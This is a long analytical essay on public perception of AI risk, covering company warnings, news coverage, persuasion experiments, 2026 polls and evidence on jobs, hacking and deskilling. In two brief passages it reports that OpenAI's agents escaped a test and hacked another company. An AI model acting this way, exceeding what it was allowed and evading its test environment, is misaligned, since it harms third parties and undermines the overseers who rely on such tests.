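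One reason to believe AI companies' warnings is that people rarely invent things that damage their own interests. American courts admit some second-hand statements for this reason. A tobacco executive who admitted in 1960 that cigarettes caused cancer would have been much more credible than one who denied it. If warnings about AI drive away customers and invite regulation, a company has little reason to issue them unless it believes them.

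But the warnings may serve the companies' interests. A program that could end the world sounds powerful, which may appeal to investors. Talk of a distant catastrophe can also draw attention away from present complaints, such as how companies use personal data. Strict rules might even help a large company if its smaller rivals can't afford to comply.

A company's warning is evidence of danger only if companies that see danger are more likely to give it than companies that see none. Some warnings are therefore much better evidence than others. A company loses very little by saying that future AI could be dangerous, but it loses sales by announcing that it has withdrawn its current model for deleting customers' files, and the customers can confirm that the files were deleted.

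Several kinds of evidence could help tell sincere warnings from publicity:

- **What the company gives up.** Delaying a profitable model is costly, while supporting a law that may never pass is cheap. Anthropic has proposed that governments should be able to block or recall dangerous AI systems. Its support would be more convincing if it continued when a government moved to block one of Anthropic's own models.
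- **What its staff say in private.** Internal emails might show engineers worrying about the same dangers, or a marketing department planning the warnings around a launch.
- **How customers react.** Researchers could show a warning to a random half of potential buyers and see whether they then rate the product as more powerful and offer more for it. If the warning put them off, the publicity explanation would look weaker, though executives might still wrongly believe that warnings sell.
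- **Whether people with nothing to sell agree.** Many university researchers signed the 2023 statement too. They have interests of their own, but most of them weren't advertising a product.

A sincere warning can still be mistaken, because sincerity doesn't make company leaders good at predicting AI's progress. Someone who distrusts AI companies can reject their reassurances and accept their warnings without contradicting herself if she has reason to think the warnings go against the companies' interests. If she accepts the warnings only because they match what she already believed, she is interpreting the news the way the firmest opponents of GM food did.

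## News coverage and persuasion experiments

Most people learn of warnings about AI from the news rather than first-hand, so their beliefs depend partly on which events journalists report and how they describe them. AI coverage has increased sharply, according to five studies cited in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). The earliest of these studies is from 2017, so the growth began well before ChatGPT.

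Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed 57 AI professionals. They found three recurring debates about how people create AI, whether it is a tool or something more like a mind, and whether to speed it up or slow it down. They also cite earlier work by Gilardi and colleagues, who proposed four narratives in AI news about extinction, harms that are already happening, balancing the two, and the benefits of developing AI as fast as possible.

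### Gloomy about AI, or gloomy in general

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared articles from 12 large English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. They had two AI models label the tone of each article and state its moral in one sentence. The morals of North American articles about AI featured risk, greed and exploitation unusually often, and progress, prosperity and cooperation unusually rarely.

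For comparison, Piper and Pearman took 1,000 articles per region that appeared in the same search but were not mainly about AI. The table shows the estimated share of articles with a negative tone.

| | North America | The other three regions |
|---|---|---|
| Articles about AI | 33.1% | 12.8% to 14.7% |
| Other articles | 40.8% | 14.9% to 24.5% |

North American articles about AI were more than twice as likely to be negative as those from any other region. But North American journalists were also more negative about other subjects, and they wrote less negatively about AI than about those subjects. The negative AI stories that someone in Toronto reads may therefore reflect her newspaper's general negativity more than they reflect AI itself.

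North American articles were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral, and this gap shrank to 5.0 points when Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone. That adjustment probably removes too much, so the comparison with other articles is better evidence. An article warning that chatbots give dangerous medical advice is negative because of what it reports about AI, so adjusting for its tone takes out some of the concern Piper and Pearman were trying to measure.

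None of this shows which region's journalists describe AI most accurately. North American newspapers may be too negative, or coverage elsewhere may be too positive. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a study of Chinese state-aligned media that found plenty of national pride and optimism about AI and almost no mention of risk.

Coverage also differs in which dangers it emphasises. Allaham and colleagues collected 31,252 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used an AI model to sort the negative effects they reported. Among the American articles in this analysis, 37% covered economic, social or environmental harm and 31% covered malicious use. Only 20% covered failures and limitations of AI systems, a category that includes both unreliable chatbots and loss of control. (The sample leaves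 out articles behind paywalls, and so a good deal of the most detailed reporting.)

Left- and right-leaning American outlets often used the same category for different fears. Right-leaning outlets wrote about misuse of AI to make it "woke", while left-leaning outlets wrote about AI that spreads far-right content. When they covered the safety of AI systems, left-leaning outlets focused on what AI does badly, while right-leaning outlets focused on abilities that might let it cause mass harm or extinction.

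YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If people simply absorbed the fears of the outlets on their own side, conservatives should have become more worried. The coverage that Allaham and colleagues studied ended in 2024, so later articles may have been different, but people also get their fears from other sources. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, brought up the film *The Terminator*.

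### Whether bad news attracts readers

Journalists have a commercial reason to be negative, though perhaps a weak one. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson et al., 2023) analysed thousands of experiments in which the website Upworthy showed random groups of visitors different headlines for the same story. For a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, enough to turn 1,000 clicks into about 1,023. Upworthy ran these tests between 2013 and 2015, so they show that readers prefer bad news in general, not that they particularly want bad news about AI.

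Even a small advantage for negative headlines can add up if editors test every headline and keep the winner. AI news would then be more negative than the events it covers, even if every article were accurate. Readers can correct for this by asking how often something happens as well as how bad it was, but news articles rarely include how many times nothing went wrong.

The effect of news also depends on whether readers trust it. Rice and Wu found that people who trusted the news media were slightly more positive about AI. That isn't what we would expect if journalists were frightening the people who trust them, but the data predate most of the alarming coverage. Readers may also trust only part of an article, for example by believing its account of how AI agents broke into a company but dismissing the prediction in its last paragraph.

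### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed publicly in the post that gave his estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. The post had more than 10 million views, according to the BBC. In a follow-up, Hubinger added that current models pose a low risk and that he was worried about the much more capable systems that might result from AI improving itself. People who saw only his first post could easily have thought he was describing the risk from current chatbots.

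Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before. But Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time, important people still working at Anthropic endorsed the warning. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, also endorsed it and saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. The computer scientist Wendy Hall was more sceptical and told the BBC that some of the messaging could be marketing before the companies sold shares to the public.

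Pollsters soon ran surveys, but few had asked the same question shortly before. The clearest comparison comes from Reuters and Ipsos polls reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in a poll that ended on 20 September, the highest since Reuters and Ipsos first asked the question in March.

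A rise of three points is small for two weeks of headlines about extinction, and it may not reflect a real change in opinion. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if the August poll was about the same size, chance could easily produce a difference of up to four points. The question was also about AI's present impact, whereas the warnings were about its future.

Comparing answers to different questions can make a trend look much more dramatic. In October 2025, 53% of Americans told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a Politico survey from 13 to 15 September 2026 in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk of this. That 63% includes 26% who chose "moderate", which is a weaker claim than "likely", and 37% who chose one of the two stronger answers. The YouGov figure isn't comparable with either the 63%, which would suggest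 a ten-point rise, or the 37%, which would suggest a 16-point fall.

Even if the three-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll was real, it is hard to say how much of it the warnings caused, because worry was already increasing before Coxon resigned. In Gallup's polls, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose by eight points in the year to May 2026, and the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% to 79%. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% to 71% over two years. Eight points a year is less than one point a month, so the existing trend could explain only part of a three-point rise, but chance could explain the rest.

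There was also a lot of other AI news. Over the summer, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test and hacked another company. In September the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and President Trump rejected the idea. Candidates in the midterm elections were arguing about data centres. Some of these events were responses to the warnings. The Blaze reports that Coxon's resignation and the statements around it prompted Anthropic's chief executive to call publicly for a slower pace. If his call alarmed people, it's unclear whether that alarm should count as an effect of the resignation.

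Nobody knows what Americans would have told Ipsos in September if Coxon had kept his job. Comparing people who followed the news with people who didn't would not settle the question, because the 69% who said in the same poll that they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown were probably already more interested in AI, and perhaps more worried about it.

A pollster already interviewing people that week could do better by comparing people interviewed on 7 September with those interviewed on the 9th. If the pollster chose the interview dates at random, the two groups should be similar apart from what they had heard. Even this comparison would measure only the immediate reaction. To find out how a particular kind of story affects people, researchers have to decide who reads it.

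### Five headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments tested the common complaint that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

Hoes and Gilardi ran the first experiment in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the samples were balanced by gender and political ideology. They were randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's were about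 its immediate harms, and the third's were about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

Participants then judged existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. For the "capability" question, they rated how likely AI was to cause *or be capable of causing* each one. Hoes and Gilardi realised after the first experiment that this wording mixed up different things, so they added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how great its impact would be. The table shows how the answers of people who had read about existential risk differed from the control group's.

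| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
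| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction in the last column is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 preregistered hypotheses. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of those tests would appear to show an effect even if the headlines had none.

In both experiments that used the five-point scale, headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. The effect was small. A difference of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 of every 100 people raising their rating by one step and the rest not changing theirs.

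The results show little sign that reading about extinction distracts people from AI's immediate risks. Only one of the seven differences for these risks is negative, and it did not recur when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question in a larger experiment. If people had a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's dangers, reading about extinction should have lowered all their ratings of immediate risks. People in every group still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

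People judged that existential risks, if they happened, would have about the same impact as immediate ones, which suggests that we shouldn't take the ratings too literally. Hardly anyone can think that a global catastrophe would matter no more than biased software. A scale that stops at 10 leaves little room to show how much worse one outcome is than another, and many people probably gave a high number to anything that sounded bad.

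It is also unclear whether the headlines changed anyone's forecast. The significant results come from the capability question, and a person can become convinced that AI could destroy humanity without thinking that outcome any more likely. The paper's main text does not report an effect estimate for the separate question about how likely existential risks are within ten years.

In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) treat the experiments as evidence that worrying about extinction doesn't distract individuals from AI's present harms, but they think it may still draw institutional attention and funding away from those harms. A person can worry about both at once, but a government that spends its safety budget on preventing extinction has less to spend on checking hiring software for bias. Experiments with headlines can't show how governments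 divide their money.

### An hour with a pessimist

A talk can give people much more of an argument than five headlines can. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Nate Soares surveyed the audience before and after Soares spoke at the university on 11 March 2026, and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares spent about 13 minutes summarising his book's argument that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, such as that AI models might understand human values fairly well because they learn from human writing. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

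Both surveys used AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment, with the added assumption that companies could develop AI largely unimpeded. Respondents chose from seven ranges. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys.

The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. As with the AI Impacts surveys, the median makes the change look larger than it was. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

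The effect depended heavily on how much people said they had already heard about the subject. (The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing at all.)

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
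| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups had given similar estimates before the talk. Confidence in the estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and it rose most among those who had heard only a little before. The share who were very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%.

We would expect this pattern if people were learning, because someone who has never heard an argument can learn more from it than someone who has heard it 20 times, and should change their views more. But we would also expect it if newcomers were easy to sway because they didn't know the counterarguments. The experts had probably heard most of the counterarguments, though only two of the ten changed their answers, which is too few to draw a conclusion from.

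The study has serious limits, several of which Kestin and Soares acknowledge. People chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, so they may not have responded as other people would. There was no control group, so the survey can't separate the effect of the talk from other effects, such as that of answering the same question twice. Some people may have felt social pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous. One of the two authors was also the speaker, and he has a book and an organisation devoted to the view that the audience moved towards. The numbers could still be right, but this is a good reason for someone else to repeat the study.

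Two further problems could have inflated the effect. Forty people answered only the first survey. If those whom Soares failed to convince were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the 89 who answered both would look more persuadable than the whole audience. People also reported their earlier exposure only after the event. Those who had just changed their minds might have underestimated how much they had known before, which would make newcomers seem more persuadable than they were.

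### Other messages

Newcomers to an issue also changed their views most in two randomised experiments about other risks. For *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives in a possible future. One experiment, with 1,007 people, used a future in which cuts to science funding led to a 14-month wait for a specialist. The other, with 894 people, used a cyberattack on satellites. The comparison groups either read a ready-made story about the same issue or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

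Writing the story made both risks feel closer to people's own lives, by 0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations compared with unrelated writing, enough to move a person from the middle of a group to about the top fifth. Support for satellite security rose by 0.67 standard deviations, but support for science funding rose by only 0.10, which could have been chance. In the science experiment, the less people knew about the issue, the more the story affected them.

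A story about how a satellite attack would ruin a reader's commute may help her see how much she depends on satellites, which is a fair reason to care more about protecting them, but it contains no evidence about how likely such an attack is. The same is presumably true of a story in which AI takes her job. It could properly change how much she minds that outcome, but if it also raised her estimate of the probability, she would be making the mistake of judging how likely the outcome is by how easily she can picture it.

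Who delivers a warning also matters. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes how the research firm Engagious tested messages meant to build support for AI regulation. Engagious told people that they should worry about catastrophic risks because the heads of AI companies, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Yet respondents supported the six policies that Engagious proposed whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This fits the polls, in which many people want stricter rules without forecasting disaster. But Engagious was testing its own messages, so its results deserve less weight than the academic experiments.

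There is much less evidence about optimistic messages. Hoes and Gilardi included a group that read only good news about AI, but their main text gives no figures for how the news changed people's views. The experiments on the affect heuristic suggest that reading it would have lowered their sense of risk.

Balanced debate is even harder to assess. The Harvard event was partly balanced, because Kestin raised objections, but Soares spoke first and answered them all. A fairer test would randomly assign people to hear Soares, an equally skilled optimist, or both. Debate may have little effect on people who already hold firm views. In one forecasting tournament, participants who disagreed about the danger of AI argued at length but hardly persuaded one another.

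These studies also don't show whether the effects last. Hoes and Gilardi questioned each participant only once, and Kestin and Soares did not survey their audience again after the evening of the lecture. Someone who leaves a lecture thinking that humanity has a 70% chance of destruction may be back at 50% a few days later. Public opinion can shift and stay there, as Pew's measure of concern did after 2023, but by then people were encountering AI every week in the news and at work, rather than once in an experiment.

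### Persuaded, but of what?

Suppose Harvard had instead invited an optimist who spoke as well as Soares, and a typical listener had lowered her estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe from 50% to 44%, rather than raising it to 57%. The size of each shift would measure how persuasive the speaker was, but not whether the listener's estimate had become more accurate. The optimist's listener would end up with a worse Brier score than she started with if the catastrophe happens, and Soares's listener would if it doesn't.

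The same holds for the polls. If concern did rise in September 2026, that shows the warnings or other news reached people and affected them, but it is not additional evidence of danger. A commentator who cites public alarm as a reason to believe the warnings is counting the warnings twice. Any evidence of danger lies in what Coxon, Hubinger and others know about AI systems, and it would be just as strong if nobody had read their posts.

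Someone who had assumed that no serious researcher feared extinction learned in September that several do, and had good reason to revise her view, but someone who already knew this had much less reason to, however striking the headlines were. A poll records both changes as the same move from "somewhat concerned" to "very concerned".

To test whether people respond to the quality of an argument, researchers could show a random half of a group a sound argument about AI and the other half a flawed one that is equally long and vivid. If the flawed argument changed people's views just as much, they would resemble the jurors in Plato's example, whom a clever lawyer could have talked into anything.

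To measure accuracy, researchers could randomly assign people to spend three months following AI news closely, following it only on optimistic sites, or avoiding it. They could then ask everyone for probabilities on questions that will be settled within a year, such as how many layoffs companies will attribute to AI. If the people who read the most alarming coverage got the best Brier scores, that coverage would have made them better informed, and if they got the worst, it would have misled them, at least about the near future.

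## Fears that can already be compared with events

Some of the harms people expect from AI would show up in payrolls, crime reports and exam results, so people can look for them now. The Pulse of NH lists the risks and benefits that Ipsos asked Americans about in October 2026. Extinction, which a third of respondents called a high risk, is the only listed risk that people can't yet compare with events.

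| Risk | See a high risk | Benefit | See a big chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% | Making everyday tasks easier | 34% |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% | US dominance in AI technology | 30% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% | Making people more productive | 20% |
| More economic inequality | 54% | Creating many new jobs | 13% |

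Ipsos gave no dates, so events so far can show whether a harm has begun and how large it is, but not whether the respondents will turn out to be right.

### Jobs so far

US unemployment was low in late 2026. The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November* (2026) reports that the rate fell to 4.0% in November, from 4.5% a year earlier, and that new claims for unemployment benefits had just reached a 57-year low. But people count as unemployed only if they are looking for work. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) reports that 178,000 people left the workforce that month while employers cut 6,000 jobs. Retirements and a crackdown on immigration have shrunk the workforce so much that economists think the country needs at most 40,000 new jobs a month to keep up, compared with more than 150,000 in 2024. AI could therefore have held back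 hiring without raising the unemployment rate.

From May 2023 to October 2026, companies announced 208,000 layoffs that they attributed to AI, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). The true number of jobs lost to AI could be lower, because executives may blame AI rather than admit that sales are weak. It could also be higher, because the count leaves out companies that shrink by not replacing people who leave.

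A similar count by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas varies widely from month to month, with 38,579 AI-related cuts in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. AI's abilities didn't fall and then recover over those months, so the swings probably reflect a few large announcements and what executives chose to say. The overall trend is still upward. Figures in Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) imply that over 60% of the AI-related cuts Challenger had recorded since 2023 came in the first ten months of 2026. Announced cuts for all reasons were 44% lower in those months than in the same months of 2025.

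Goldman also estimates that data-centre building has raised construction employment by 319,000 jobs above the industry's trend since 2022. Subtracting the layoffs from this figure would not give AI's net effect on jobs, because the two figures cover different periods and the layoff figure counts announcements, while the construction figure is the gap between actual employment and a trend line. Even if the net effect were positive, the new construction jobs would do little for a graphic designer who lacks the skills to fill them.

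Goldman's estimate of how AI affects hiring is a more useful figure. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that, by this estimate, AI removes about 25,000 jobs a month by replacing workers and adds about 9,000 by making workers more useful. The net loss of 16,000 a month is noticeable but far from a collapse in an economy that has added an average of 70,000 jobs a month this year.

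Employers' answers to surveys also suggest a small effect on jobs. The OECD (2026), an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries. Among companies that used AI, 39% had increased their staff in the past year and 11% had reduced it, compared with reductions at 12% of companies that didn't use AI. Growing companies may be more likely to adopt AI, so these figures don't show that AI creates jobs. Only 9% of the AI-using companies that cut staff said AI had played an important part, which is about 1% of all companies using it.

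Business surveys from other organisations differ slightly. AI News (2026) describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, in which more than 90% of firms reported that AI had not measurably changed their headcount in three years. *AI impact on employment 2026* (De Lima, Johnston and Malin, 2026) found that the share of businesses that had cut staff because of AI was five percentage points larger than the share that had added staff. A year earlier, the two shares had been equal or the share adding staff had been slightly larger.

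Workers' own impressions are gloomier. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI. The share could be this high even if AI has taken few jobs, because everyone who knows a laid-off person can answer yes. Many of them will only be guessing at the reason for the layoff. According to Sostav's *ИИ пока не приводит к массовым увольнениям*, 8% of workers in the OECD survey knew of AI-related job cuts at their own company, and 16% were seriously afraid of losing their job to AI within a year.

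### People starting their careers

The strongest evidence of harm concerns young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed the payroll records of between 3.5 and 5 million Americans through June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups according to how many of their tasks AI could speed up or take over. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers who had started in exposed occupations, there were now 89, whereas there would have been 110 if the two sets of occupations had kept pace:

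89 / 110 ≈ 0.81

Employment was therefore 19% lower than it would have been, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Most of the gap comes from companies hiring fewer beginners, so the figure doesn't mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew by 4%.

The pattern is roughly what we would expect if AI were the cause. The gap is largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology companies. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their payroll records than in national surveys. Some of the gap between exposed and unexposed occupations appeared before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their figures as early indicators, not an estimate of AI's effect.

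Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same damage in unemployment and didn't find it. They used a monthly government survey to track unemployment among people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree. Unemployment in this group is always higher in summer, when new graduates start looking for work, so they compared June to August 2026 with the same months in earlier years. Unemployment didn't jump, nor did it rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without a degree. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

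Both studies could be right. A graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and takes a job in a café is missing from the count of young programmers, but she isn't unemployed. The government survey also includes too few people to measure such narrow groups precisely, so it could miss a modest effect.

The gap may have causes other than AI. KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that David Deming, an economist at Harvard, isn't convinced that AI is to blame, and discusses remote work as a possible cause. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was related to how easily people could do a job remotely. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found remains when they account for remote work. Journal du Net's *L'OCDE affirme que l'IA ne provoque pas de "baisse généralisée" de l'emploi* (2026) reports the OECD's view that young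 people's difficulties finding work began before generative AI, though AI has probably contributed.

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews another explanation. People leave the 22-to-25 group when they turn 26, so when companies stop hiring for any reason, this group shrinks first. That would explain the gap only if hiring had slowed more in AI-exposed occupations, for example because software companies hired too many people after the pandemic.

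AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations, but nobody can yet say how much of the 19% is due to AI. The effects are easier to see in narrower markets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research on an online freelance marketplace where writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% four months after ChatGPT came out. Infobae reports that employment in American call centres is 39% below its trend.

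### Why the 20-year question stays open

These figures don't show whether the 71% of Americans who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years are right. Suppose that in one future AI reduces the number of jobs by 15% by 2046, and that in another, new kinds of work replace every job it eliminates. In both, companies might spend the first few years experimenting, hire fewer juniors for the most exposed roles and leave total employment almost unchanged. Someone who saw this pattern in 2026 would therefore learn very little about which future to expect.

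Most companies are still experimenting with AI. Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026) reports that, in an OECD survey of nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries, fewer than 10% used generative AI for work every day. Low unemployment now can't show what will happen when most people use AI intensively, because so few do yet. Goldman's forecast that AI will displace about 9% of American workers over a decade, described in IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026), wouldn't settle the 20-year question even if it proved correct, because displaced workers may find other jobs.

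Fears with earlier dates have been less accurate. Fairlie and Wu quote Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, who worried that the graduates of 2026 could face their highest unemployment in years, but by August that hadn't happened. Sam Altman of OpenAI has also said he expected AI to have displaced more workers by now.

### Hacking

AI systems have already done what the 73% feared. OpenAI's agents hacked another company in the summer of 2026. By the autumn, attackers were deliberately using AI agents. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has reported a clear rise in such attacks since September, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers used AI programs designed to help organisations test their own defences. These programs search for systems connected to the internet and quickly try lists of weak passwords. Some attackers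 broke into systems or disrupted services.

The NCSC found that the attacks exploited familiar kinds of weakness, but did so faster, because AI can find in minutes a weakness that might have gone unnoticed for years. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026) adds that the attacks are also cheap and persistent. Ipsos asked about AI hacking "secure" systems. A system with a guessable password is hardly secure, but its customers still lose their data when it is hacked.

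The FBI issued a similar warning on 5 December. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports that hackers had been using AI since at least October to attack critical infrastructure, government bodies and law enforcement with little human involvement. Officials suspected that hackers linked to China had used one of these AI tools to enter an unclassified CIA system and an FBI database of warrants. US agencies have not publicly confirmed China's involvement, and China denies it.

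It is less clear that AI has increased the total damage. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) reports that the NCSC helped with 337 cases in the year to August 2026, 80 of them nationally significant. In the previous year it handled 429 incidents, nearly half of them nationally significant, according to TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025). If the NCSC counted the same way in both years, nationally significant incidents fell by more than half while AI was getting much better at hacking. But the later count stops just before the rise the NCSC noticed in September, so the next count will be a better test.

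One official forecast has already come partly true. In a 2025 assessment, the NCSC said that by 2027 AI would almost certainly help attackers exploit known flaws, leading to more attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes. Attacks did increase before 2027, but the attacks behind the rise since September mostly relied on weak passwords and exposed systems rather than missing fixes.

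Defenders benefit from the same abilities. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* describes a British pilot in which AI found hundreds of potential flaws in government code. Finding a flaw helps only if someone repairs it before an attacker exploits it, which favours organisations with money and staff. The NCSC warns of a widening gap between organisations that use AI to defend themselves and those with weak security. A bank may therefore become safer than it was in 2022 while a small-town clinic becomes less safe, and the national total could rise or fall.

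### Losing the ability to decide

A short experiment can show whether people get worse at a task after relying on AI for it, but it can't directly test the fear that people will lose the ability to make their own decisions, because that loss would take years.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested how chatbots affect learning among nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. In maths practice sessions, some classes could use an ordinary chatbot, others used a version that gave hints rather than answers, and the rest had no AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam that everyone took without AI. Students who had received hints did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI, so the harm seems to have come from getting answers too easily.

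Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found signs of a similar loss among experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. Before the clinics introduced AI to help with colonoscopies, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, in colonoscopies done without AI at the same clinics, they found them in 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so the two groups of patients may have differed, but a drop of that size could mean missed cancers if the software fails.

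Both results are good reasons to worry about particular skills, but they are weak evidence that people will be unable to make decisions in general. A student who is worse at algebra can still choose a career or a political party. Losing a skill also isn't always a net harm. If the software is always available and doctors using it find more growths than they ever did alone, patients are better off, though their care now depends on it.

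### Inequality

Among Democrats, 66% saw a high risk of greater inequality, compared with 36% of Republicans, but people with high and low incomes gave similar answers. The evidence on inequality is mixed.

AI can narrow the gap between the best workers and others among people who have jobs. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) cites research in which an AI assistant raised workers' productivity on average and helped novices much more than experienced staff, partly by passing on what the best workers did. Suppose a beginner handles 10 insurance claims a day and an expert handles 20, and an assistant raises these to 14 and 21. The beginner's output rises from half of the expert's to two-thirds.

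But the company may then decide it needs fewer beginners. The people it doesn't hire gain nothing from the assistant, and a study of its employees would leave them out. Goldman's research suggests this may matter. Goldman found that the gap in unemployment between entry-level and experienced workers had widened by 0.6 percentage points compared with the years before the pandemic, and the gap in pay by 1.3%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little sign so far that AI has affected base pay, so the pay gap may have other causes.

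The gap in AI use between large and small companies is also growing. OECD figures put it at 23 percentage points in 2023 and 35 in 2025. Shareholders may also gain more than employees. Goldman estimates that rising AI-related share prices added about 0.4 percentage points to US consumer spending growth over the past year, and people without shares had no such gains to spend. These are reasons to expect more inequality, but none of them measures AI's effect on the overall distribution of income or wealth, so the fear is plausible and largely untested.

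### Benefits that people can measure

The 38% of Americans who told Ipsos there was little or no chance of AI making people more productive were probably too pessimistic. In three field experiments with 4,867 software developers, Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues found that those with access to an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks. But when Joel Becker and colleagues at the research organisation METR had 16 experienced developers work on code they knew well, the developers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025, even though they believed AI had made them 20% faster.

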